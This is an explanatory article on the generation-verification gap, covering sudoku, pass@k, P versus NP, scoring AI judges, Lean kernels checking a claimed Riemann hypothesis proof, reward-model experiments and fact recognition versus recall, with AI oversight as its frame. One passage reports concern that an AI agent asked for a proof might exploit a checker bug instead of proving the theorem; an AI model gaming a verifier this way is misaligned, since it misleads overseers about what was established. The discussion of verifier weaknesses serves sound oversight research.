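# The generation-verification gap: can models judge outputs they cannot produce?

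## What it means to judge an output one cannot produce

The generation-verification gap is the amount by which a system is better at judging answers than at producing them. Researchers mostly use the term for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but people show the same gap. They can pick a name out of a list after failing to recall it, or see that a poem is good without being able to write one. The gap matters in practice for AI because developers train models on the judgments of other models, and people increasingly have to approve work they could not have done themselves. When a model's work is beyond what its overseer (the person or model responsible for judging it) could produce, the overseer is useful only if it can still judge that work.

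### Four jobs on one puzzle

A small sudoku is enough to separate the jobs involved. The player fills a four-by-four grid so that every row, every column and every two-by-two corner box holds the digits 1 to 4 once each, leaving the printed digits alone:

```
1 . | . 4
. . | 1 .
----+----
. 1 | . .
4 3 | . .
```

**Generation** is producing an answer from the task alone, here by deduction. The bottom row lacks a 1 and a 2. The third column already has a 1, so the missing 1 goes in the bottom right corner and the 2 goes beside it. Continuing this way gives the rows 1234, 3412, 2143 and 4321, the only grid that fits.

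**Verification** means marking a finished grid as right or wrong or, given two grids, ranking one above the other. For example, in a grid with the rows 1234, 3412, 2134 and 4321, every row and box contains all four digits, but the third column reads 3, 1, 3, 2, so the grid is wrong. A verifier can reach that verdict without having solved the puzzle, by checking at most four rows, four columns and four boxes and comparing the grid with the printed digits.

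**Critique** is saying in words what is wrong, here that the third column has two 3s and no 4, and the fourth has two 4s and no 3. This gives more information than a verdict, but it doesn't specify a repair, because it leaves open which of the two 3s is out of place. **Correction** is turning the flawed grid into a better one, here by swapping the last two digits of the third row. Swapping the last two digits of the top row would also make every row, column and box valid, but the answer would be wrong because the swap overwrites the printed 4. A corrector can also discard the grid and solve the puzzle from scratch, which is just generation again. Anyone who sees a model "correct" an answer therefore has to ask whether it repaired the original or generated a new one.

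A generator, a verifier and a critic are systems doing the corresponding jobs, and one model may do all of them.

### What "cannot produce" can mean

A language model usually samples each token from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question wrongly on one attempt and correctly on another. This makes it ambiguous to say that a model "cannot" do a task. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k sampled answers is right.

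In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 1,000 very hard nine-by-nine sudoku puzzles and drew 32 answers to each of 256 new ones. They then repeated the exercise with easier versions, which they made by blanking out a fixed number of cells in the solved grid.

| Blank cells | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.1% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
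| 16 | 55.9% | 68.6% | 71.9% |
| 32 | 8.7% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| 45–64 (the original hard puzzles) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model can solve puzzles with 32 blanks, but only rarely, and extra attempts nearly double its score. On the original puzzles, it failed in all 8,192 attempts.

The arithmetic behind such tables is short. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are right, then pass@k for that task is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

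the chance that $k$ answers taken from the pool without replacement include a right one. Two right answers in 32 give a pass@1 of 6%, a pass@8 of 44% and a pass@32 of 100%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) recommends this estimator because the obvious shortcut, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, comes out too low (40% for eight attempts in the same example).

Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct, but someone still has to identify that answer. This is easy for sudoku. In *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), a model solved 53% of 1,000 unseen puzzles, and the selection step chose the right grid whenever it was among the candidates. Where no simple check exists, a high pass@k may be of little use to someone who has to pick one answer.

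A model can also fail every sampled attempt at a question it is able to answer. If it gets a question right once in a hundred attempts on average, it will still get all of 128 attempts wrong more than a quarter of the time. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) took factual questions whose right answer had not appeared in any of 128 samples. They then trained the models further, rewarding right answers to other questions, and the models' top answer became right for 6 to 13% of the questions they had previously failed. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models already had some of those facts but hardly ever expressed them.

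Sometimes the obstacle to producing an answer is the amount of computation it takes. In *Sudoku-Bench* (2025), a test built on sudoku variants with unusual rules, models solved 40 to 73% of the four-by-four puzzles and almost none of the nine-by-nine ones. In April 2026 Davis and colleagues gave 200 of their hard standard puzzles to three leading models, which solved none. By October newer models solved between 44 and 68% of a set of 50, at an average cost of $0.19 to $1.42 a puzzle. Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 54%, ran into the limit on output length on 14 of the 50, so its score reflects that limit as well as its ability. Most of the wrong grids the models returned broke a row, column or box rule, and a program that checked the 27 rows, columns and boxes would have caught those with almost no computation.

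A model may also be unable to produce an output because it lacks training. The same team built a network a thousandth the size of their small language model, designed it for step-by-step elimination, and trained it on 1,000 puzzles. It solved 99.99% of 422,786 test puzzles. Claims that training lets a model exceed its old limits need care, because those limits are estimated from finite samples. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents, which are models that act over several steps, solved problems after reward-based training that the untrained agent could not solve "at any sampling budget". The paper supports this with a lead of 4 percentage points at 64 attempts on one category of task. This is good evidence of a change, but it doesn't show how the untrained agent would do with a thousand attempts.

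The cases in later sections fall at different points on this range. A proof checker never writes a proof, no matter how many times it is run. A model that gets a fact wrong may need only a little more training to get it right, and a model that grades a competition proof might have found the proof itself if given fifty attempts. Someone checking research may be unable to produce it only because they don't have the years it took.

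### Why checking ought to be easier

The expectation that judging is easier than producing has a precise source in computer science. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* illustrates it with a housing problem. An organiser must choose 100 of 400 students for a dormitory, and the Dean has listed pairs of students who may not both get in. Checking a proposed hundred means looking up 4,950 pairs, which is trivial for a computer. Finding a hundred that passes seems hopeless by brute force, because there are more possible choices than atoms in the known universe.

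NP is the class of yes-or-no problems, such as "is there an acceptable hundred?", for which every yes answer has a solution that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP. Whether P and NP are the same is the P versus NP question, which Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin formulated independently in 1971.

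Yato and Seta (2003), in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles*, proved that sudoku is NP-complete, so a fast general method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. The theorem concerns boards that can grow without limit, not the fixed newspaper size. The proof in the University of Oxford's *NP-completeness of SUDOKU* uses boards of n² by n² cells. Yato and Seta mainly studied a different task, finding another solution when one is already known, and proved that this is also NP-complete for sudoku. How easy an output is to check therefore depends on what one wants to know about it. A person can confirm in seconds that a grid is *a* solution but has no quick way of telling whether it is the only one.

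Nobody has proved that finding a solution is harder than checking one, though most computer scientists believe it, as Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls a long-standing "warmup" for P ≠ NP. Aaronson now thinks a proof that P ≠ NP is near. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, does not expect to live to see one, and adds in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that the answer might change little in practice. P could equal NP through a method too slow to use, or differ from NP while existing programs still handle the instances people care about.

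So the theory supports a conjecture only about the worst cases of large problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Many tasks fall outside that group. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. An answer key or a good set of software tests can make a hard check easy, but someone has to prepare it first. Researchers disagree about whether checking is generally easier than producing.

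Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, argue that people use the one phrase "generation-verification gap" for at least three different things:

- A factual gap is one between recognising and recalling. A model may accept that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it names the capital. Accepting takes a single yes or no, while naming means finding the right words among everything the model could write.
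- A computational gap is the sudoku kind, where an answer is laborious to find and quick to test. Davidson and colleagues call generation "provably harder" for many such problems, which goes beyond what anyone has proved about NP.
- An aesthetic gap is one of taste. Readers recognise Shakespeare's brilliance without being able to match or even explain it, and language models can prefer a stronger model's text to their own.

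Some of these kinds are easier to study in experiments than others. Facts have clear right answers, and experimenters can trace them to particular training sentences in a controlled experiment. Computational tasks also have clear answers, but the skill behind them draws on scattered training material that is hard to pin down. Taste has neither clear right answers nor a source that is easy to trace. Real work often mixes all of them. For example, the examiner of a history thesis checks dates, follows an argument and judges the prose.

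### Scoring a judge

Suppose 90 of a model's 100 answers are right. A verifier that accepts every answer is 90% accurate but catches none of the errors. A verifier that accepts 80% of the right answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones is only 80% accurate, even though it catches eight of the ten errors. According to Davidson and colleagues, when one candidate in ten is wrong, a verifier's accuracy is informative only if it exceeds 90%.

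The usual remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right outputs accepted and the share of wrong outputs rejected. The verifier that accepts everything now scores (100 + 0)/2 = 50%, the same as guessing, and the other still scores 80%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which plain and balanced accuracy rank two automated judges differently. The judges screened 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and Judge B caught 47, but B raised fewer false alarms. B therefore scores higher on plain accuracy, by 90% to 85%, while A scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 81% to 75%.

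Balanced accuracy also determines how much a judge shrinks the measured difference between two models. Twice the balanced accuracy, minus one, is the fraction of the true difference that appears in the judge's verdicts. If one model breaks a rule 10 percentage points more often than another, a judge with a balanced accuracy of 75% will show a difference of about 5 points.

However, it treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, which an overseer of dangerous work would not. It also doesn't show that when errors are rare, most of the flags raised by even a decent judge are false alarms. Judge A flagged 196 responses, and 133 of them were fine. Any verification score also depends on which wrong answers the verifier is given. "The capital of France is Banana" is easier to reject than "The capital of France is London", so an experimenter can make a verifier look good by choosing obviously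 wrong answers.

Subtracting a generation score from a verification score can also mislead, because the two tasks have different chance rates. Tossing a coin gives the right verdict 50% of the time, while filling the ten blanks of the small sudoku at random succeeds about once in a million tries. A model that verifies at 60% and generates at 40% therefore has a 20-point gap in favor of verification, even though it is a poor judge and a fairly capable solver.

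### Three questions for every case

The first step in evaluating any judge is to measure how often it is right on each kind of output and compare that with the accuracy of guessing.

The next question is whether a model's judging shows that it has the underlying skill. A few lines of code can check any sudoku solution without being able to solve a sudoku, so even perfect judging doesn't require any ability to produce. The question is harder for people, because a chess commentator who reliably spots blunders seems to know something about how to play. Philosophers disagree about how much of this know-how a critic must have.

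A newspaper editor can avoid printing wrong sudoku solutions with a few lines of code that check the rules, because those rules cover every mistake a solver could make. Few tasks have rules this complete. A model that oversees another model by recognising the usual mistakes may do very well until the other model makes an unusual one.

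## Checkers that have no skill at the task

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that instead of a paper Alpöge published a four-page note and source code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The code ran to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read in a day. By the next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, had certified the proof as correct using programs that cannot find proofs themselves.

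### What a proof checker does to one line

Programming languages sort objects into types, such as "whole number" or "piece of text". In Lean, every mathematical statement is also a type, and an object of that type is a proof of the statement. To check a proof, a program works out the object's type and compares it with the type the author declared.

Here is a complete theorem in one line:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := And.intro h.right h.left
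```

The part before `:=` is the statement that if `h` is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" holds, and the part after it is the proof. Lean's kernel, the small central program that every proof has to pass, then checks the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, describes this process.

1. The kernel confirms that nothing earlier has the name `swap` and that the statement is well formed, with no undefined variables.
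2. It works out what the proof proves. Since `h` proves "p and q", `h.right` proves q and `h.left` proves p. The rule `And.intro` takes a proof of one statement and a proof of another and returns a proof of the two joined by "and", in that order. The whole expression therefore proves "q and p".
3. It compares this with the declared statement. They match, so the kernel accepts the theorem and stores it for later lines to use.

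If `h.left` came before `h.right`, the expression would prove "p and q", and the kernel would reject the line, even though the two statements are obviously equivalent. The comparison sometimes takes calculation. For example, a proof that 4 = 4 also counts as a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, but the kernel has to compute the sum to confirm this. The kernel never has to choose a step, because the proof already contains every choice.

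People and models rarely write proofs in this much detail. They mostly use tactics, which are programs that search for a proof and write it out in the kernel's language. Tactics can be complicated and have bugs, because the kernel checks every proof they produce. A user needs to trust only this small checker, not the search. *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls this design the de Bruijn criterion.

So a harder theorem makes the proof longer without making the checker larger. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) converted Alpöge's proof into the kernel's language, producing a 61.6-gigabyte file. One checker, con-leche, checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads.

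In principle, anyone with a checker could find a proof by running it on every possible file in order of length and stopping at the first one that passes. But the number of possible files as long as Alpöge's has about 148 billion digits, so this search is infeasible. The skill in mathematics lies in knowing which files to try, and the checker has none of that skill.

### What the November checks covered

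The kernel can accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem. Lean lets an author declare any statement as an axiom, and the kernel accepts whatever follows from it, so someone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by assuming it. An author could also give the name `RiemannHypothesis` to an easier statement and prove that. The checks therefore had to cover more than the individual steps.

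The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that the proof met. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement, which was already part of Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Volunteers had put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. The kernels checked an exported copy that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the source could have interfered with them.

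Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that Lean's kernel accepted every one. The release's five theorems, which include a version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems those five rely on and found no errors.

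On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems, about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein checked this proof too, and six kernels accepted it.

Some runs ended without a verdict. Sutherland found that five of the original files exceeded a step limit in one checker, lean4lean, and passed once he had raised the limit. An older version of con-leche declined the whole proof because it didn't support one construction, which a newer version did. Anyone who uses a checker has to distinguish these failures to decide from rejections.

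People use so many kernels because a kernel is also a program and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few serious bugs for many years, until AI models became good at looking for them in 2026. Some people then began to worry that an AI agent asked for a proof might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* still classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends the stricter checks for them.

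Breitner responded by supervising Claude in writing con-leche, which comes with a proof of its own reliability. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of a false statement, as long as set theory is consistent. This is about as strong as a guarantee on a judge can get, but it has gaps. The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in theory undermine both checkers. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have a fault, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into a second programming language with a different compiler.

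### What the checker leaves to people

A kernel can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

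That slip is harmless, because a sound kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement. A slip that makes the formal statement trivially true is much more dangerous. If Mathlib had mistakenly defined the zeta function as 1 everywhere, the function would have no zeros, any statement about all of its zeros would be vacuously true, and every kernel would accept a very short proof of the "Riemann hypothesis".

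In this case there is good reason to trust the statement. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12 .$$

A number theorist can compare this with a textbook in a minute. The condition $s\neq 1$ is needed because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the condition excludes the artificial value. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the theory of these functions to Mathlib, including a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. That project used the same definition of the zeta function, and a badly wrong definition would probably have caused trouble there.

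Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, understanding the statement takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, which an AI wrote, and nobody claims to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is a reasonable argument, since a mistake in one definition would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false. But it shows only that the statement is likely to be right, and formal proof was supposed to remove the need for arguments about likelihood.

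Sometimes the Lean code doesn't cover a paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. A reader who saw only that "the proof is checked in Lean" would wrongly think that the check covered the conjecture.

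A kernel also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. It would give the same verdict on a proof built on a new idea as on a gigantic calculation. When the Lean community certified the proof, it said it looked forward to work explaining the new ideas. Rubinstein started on this at once, with help from three AI systems, and had a 265-page draft guide by 22 November. The draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler-looking claims and proves none of them outright. For now, mathematicians can be sure that the hypothesis is true, but they can't yet follow why.

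This still puts an overseer in a very good position. To rely on the result, they need to understand only one formula and the definitions behind it, while the kernels check the 17 million lines. This works because the goal can be written as a formal statement and the output includes every step. Most mathematical proofs are written in ordinary prose, so judging them requires a different kind of grader.

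### A model that recognises routes it cannot find

People wrote the rules of Lean's kernel by hand, so it is not very surprising that the kernel can check proofs but not find them. A language model, by contrast, learns from examples, and someone might expect a model that has learned to recognise right answers to have also gained some ability to produce them.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this with Hamiltonian cycles in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. If five towns, A to E, are connected by roads AB, BC, CD, DE, EA and AC, then the order A, B, C, D, E is a Hamiltonian cycle because a road joins each town to the next and E back to A. The order A, C, B, D, E is not, because no road joins B and D. Checking an order takes one lookup per town, but finding a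 Hamiltonian cycle in a large graph is believed to be hard in the same sense as solving a large sudoku.

The experiment came out of a practical question about reward models, which are models that score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. There are two common ways to turn a language model into one:

- An explicit reward model adds a scoring head, a small extra component that reads the model's internal representation of the question and answer and puts out a number.
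- An implicit reward model has no extra part. It reads the score off the probability that the model itself gives to the answer, compared with the probability before training:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model after training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before training and $\beta$ a fixed positive number. An answer gets a high score if training has made the model more likely to write it.

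Other researchers had noticed that implicit reward models often do worse on new examples. One suggested reason was that these models have to learn to generate answers as well as verify them, because they can raise the score of a right answer only by becoming more likely to produce it. If so, they should do especially badly on a task where producing an answer is much harder than judging one.

Razin and colleagues built both kinds from Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Each training example described a graph with at least one Hamiltonian cycle and gave two orderings of its points, one that formed a cycle and one that did not. They trained the models to score the cycle higher than the other ordering, then tested them on new pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

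Both models ranked every training pair correctly. On the new pairs, the explicit model was right 98.0% of the time and the implicit model 99.3%, averaged over three runs. When the implicit model had to write cycles itself, it didn't produce a single correct one. It failed even on its training graphs, although it had been shown a correct cycle for each and could pick that cycle out every time.

The result is more striking for the implicit model than it would have been for the explicit one, because the implicit model uses the same probabilities to judge and to write. It has no separate component that could have learned to judge while the rest of the model learned nothing.

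### How the same probabilities can judge well and generate badly

This happens because the score depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, while writing the answer depends on how high that probability is. An answer that has become a hundred times more likely can still be very unlikely.

Razin and colleagues make this exact in their Theorem 1. They call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every right answer at least $\delta$ higher than every wrong answer to the same question, where $\delta$ is some positive number. A model like this ranks every possible pair correctly. Write $\mathcal{C}(x)$ for the set of right answers to $x$. The theorem says that an implicit reward model can be a verifier with margin $\delta$ even if, for every question,

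$$\pi(\mathcal{C}(x)\mid x)\;\le\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{C}(x)\mid x)\cdot e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

In words, perfect judging is compatible with the total probability of right answers growing by no more than a fixed factor.

Suppose that right answers start with a total probability of one in a billion and that $e^{\delta/\beta}$ is 100. The proof constructs the new model directly:

1. Multiply the probability of every right answer by 100 and leave the wrong answers alone. Right answers now add up to one in ten million.
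2. The probabilities no longer sum to 1. They sum to $Z = 1 + 99\times10^{-9}$, so divide all of them by $Z$. This lowers each one by about a ten-millionth of its value.
3. Work out the scores. A right answer has gone up by a factor of $100/Z$, so it scores $\beta\ln 100-\beta\ln Z$, which equals $\delta-\beta\ln Z$. A wrong answer has changed by a factor of $1/Z$ and scores $-\beta\ln Z$.

Every right answer scores exactly $\delta$ higher than every wrong one, so the verifier is perfect. Yet the model gives a right answer slightly less than once in ten million attempts. With a factor of 1.01 instead of 100, the margin would be smaller, but the ranking would still be perfect and the model would be hardly any better at generating than before.

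A corollary extends this to questions of increasing length. Razin and colleagues call a model an efficient generator if its chance of a right answer shrinks no faster than one over a fixed power of the question's length, so that a manageable number of attempts is enough to find one. They prove that if the original model isn't an efficient generator, the perfect verifier doesn't have to be one either. For example, if the chance of a correct cycle halves with every town added to the map, a hundredfold improvement in that chance offsets fewer than seven extra towns.

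The theorem shows only that such a model exists. The proof constructs it by starting from the full set of right answers and adjusting their probabilities one by one, but does not show that training would find this model or that a real network could represent it. The theorem holds even for questions that nobody knows how to check. The evidence that a model can learn to judge this way comes from the experiment.

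### Fixed rules and familiar mistakes

Lean's kernels and the Pythia model show that a system can judge outputs well without being able to produce them. But both work on tasks where a fixed rule decides every case. A proof is correct if each step has the type it should, and a route is valid if a road joins each town to the next. A program of a few lines would have scored 100% on Razin and colleagues' test, so the experiment is interesting as evidence about models rather than as a way to check routes.

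The test also included only one kind of wrong answer, an ordering of the graph's points that did not form a cycle. The model never had to reject a route that skipped a point or visited one twice, so its 99.3% score is weak evidence of how it would handle such routes.

Even 99.3% accuracy falls far short of the theorem's perfect verifier. Suppose someone drew ten million answers from the model in the worked example and used a verifier with this accuracy to find the one right answer. If the verifier did as well on these answers as it did on the test, about 70,000 wrong ones would score higher than the right one. A sound kernel, by contrast, accepts no false proofs, however many it checks.

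A learned judge may also rely on something other than the rule. In another part of the study, Razin and colleagues trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, using six different language models. On new pairs from the same collection, the implicit models scored 97.2% and the explicit ones 97.1%. On a second collection of mathematics solutions, written differently, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, which is close to chance. Razin and colleagues attribute the drop to the implicit models' dependence on the particular words in an answer. Training that raises the score of one solution may not raise the score of another that says the same thing in different words, and may even lower it. On programming tasks, however, the implicit models did better, scoring 74.0% to the explicit models' 60.4%. A developer who tested the implicit models only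 on the first mathematics collection would not have discovered the weakness. Proof checkers don't have it, since renaming every variable in Alpöge's proof would not change the kernels' verdict.

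## Models that recognise facts they cannot recall

A program can check a proof or a route by applying rules to it. But nothing in a factual claim such as "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club" shows whether it is true, so a model that judges the claim without looking it up has to rely on what it learned in training. One might expect a model that has learned the fact to be able to state it too.

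People often recognise facts they cannot recall. Psychologists define recall as producing something from memory, and recognition as identifying it when it is presented. For facts, recall is a kind of generation and recognition a kind of verification. Davidson and colleagues tested whether language models can also recognise facts they cannot recall. They used invented facts so that they could control how often a model was exposed to each one.

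### Learning and forgetting invented facts

The team created 25 facts in each of six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias) and ten paraphrases of each, which made 1,500 training sentences. One of the facts is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. It leads to three kinds of question:

- **Recall:** What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?
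- **Recognition:** Is Hoibalbali the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?
- **Corrupted recognition:** Is Hoibalbali the cure for malaria?

The team trained the models only on the sentences, not on the questions. Because models tend to answer yes to whatever they are asked, the team worded each recognition question in two ways, asking whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect.

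The corrupted question is fairly easy, because a model may already know how doctors treat malaria. Davidson and colleagues used real diseases because nobody could say for certain that the drug Hoibalbali doesn't cure another invented one. As a result, a model could do well on these questions by learning only that Hoibalbali goes with strange-sounding diseases.

The experiment used a small model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four open model families: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2.

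In the first phase, the models trained repeatedly on the same sentences, and all eight learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. Recognition could be well above chance while recall was still near zero. More training usually closed the gap, and larger models closed it faster, but the smaller Phi-4 model never did. Training loss, the measure of error that developers watch during training, could fall steadily throughout this period, so developers could not tell from it when the gap opened or closed.

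In the second phase, the models trained on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in the larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts.

Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, had found the same order with whole sentences. Orhan trained 19 models on 600 sentences from recent blog posts. After seeing each sentence once, nearly all the models could tell it from a new one with high accuracy, even when the new one differed by a single synonym. Most needed three exposures before they could complete a sentence from its first half. Recognition also survived later training better than recall did. But the models only had to recognise sentences they had seen, not judge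 whether they were true.

### What happens when a fact changes

In the third phase, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer, such as a different cure for the same disease, and continued training. The models now gave the new answer and almost never the old one when asked for it, but still accepted both when asked to judge each answer.

This is probably because the training data contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. Real updates are similar, since an article about a company's new chief executive doesn't usually list the older articles that are now out of date.

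This makes a verifier unreliable on facts that change. Suppose a model accepts the current answer 95% of the time, accepts the previous answer 90% of the time, and rejects random names 95% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is 95% on a test where the wrong answers are random names, but only (95 + 10)/2 = 52.5%, barely better than guessing, on a test where they are previous answers. A person or model that learned the fact before it changed is likely to give the previous answer.

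In this situation, recall is the better check. An overseer could ask the verifier for its own answer and compare it with the one under review. The models in the experiment recalled only the new answer, so the old one would not match.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same effect in two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly US song chart. They asked the models whether a particular song had held a given position in a given week. Some false claims named a random song from the top ten, and others named the song that had held the same position up to five weeks earlier or later. The models rejected claims with songs from nearby weeks less often than claims with random songs, and the difference was largest for songs one week away.

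This is weaker evidence than the training experiment, because a song's chart position for a given week never goes out of date. Gemini 3 Flash also confused a week with the following one about as easily as with the previous one, which looks more like mixing up similar facts than holding on to old ones. GPT 5.4, however, did favour songs from earlier weeks.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

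Nobody outside OpenAI and Google knows how often a given fact appeared in their models' training data, so Davidson and colleagues compared kinds of facts that differ in how much people write about them. They asked the models for closing levels of the S&P 500 stock index, NBA basketball scores and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. For the recognition test, they made false versions by changing index levels by up to 2% and scores by 1 to 10 points, and by replacing two of the five lottery numbers.

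The results fell into three regimes:

1. With too little exposure, a model can neither recall nor recognise the fact.
2. With somewhat more, it can recognise the fact but usually can't recall it.
3. With enough, it can do both.

Older events mostly fell into the first two regimes and recent ones into the third. Index levels reached the third regime earliest, followed by basketball scores. Lottery numbers did not fully reach it for any year.

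Basketball games from around 2013 are an example of the middle regime. GPT 5.4 recalled the score half the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If its verdicts on a true and a false score for the same game are independent, the model will accept only the true score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the false score 2.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.12). Otherwise it will accept both or neither.

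Averaged over the three kinds of facts, the scores were:

| Model | Recalls the fact | Accepts the true version | Rejects the false version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% |

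Davidson and colleagues measure the gap by subtracting recall from balanced accuracy. GPT 5.4 Nano has the largest gap, 39 points, although its balanced accuracy is below chance. It also refused most recall questions about the less-covered events, while no model refused a recognition question. Part of the gap in the GPT models therefore comes from refusals. Refusals can't be the only cause, though, since Gemini 3 Flash never refused and still has a gap of 20 points.

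Some of the remaining gap probably reflects partial knowledge. A model that remembers only which team won can reject any score in which the other team wins, but it can't state the real score.

Two models can also make the same errors, which makes a second model a less independent check. Of the false index levels, 3.0% were accepted by both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. If their errors had been unrelated, that share would have been about 0.9%.

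### Why Natural Questions showed no gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found almost no generation-verification gap on factual questions. They gave models 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions collection. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer "Correct" or "Incorrect". The researchers then kept the 20% of answers that the model rated highest and measured how much more accurate these were than the full set.

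| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy of all answers | Gain from selection (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 6.5% | −0.06 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.79 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.28 |

Song and colleagues also tested 17 models from other families, and none gained more than 0.76 points. The method can work, since it improved the same Qwen-2 models by 2.4 to 5.3 points on school mathematics problems. Song and colleagues suggest that a model can answer a factual question only if it has learned the fact, and that checking the answer adds almost nothing.

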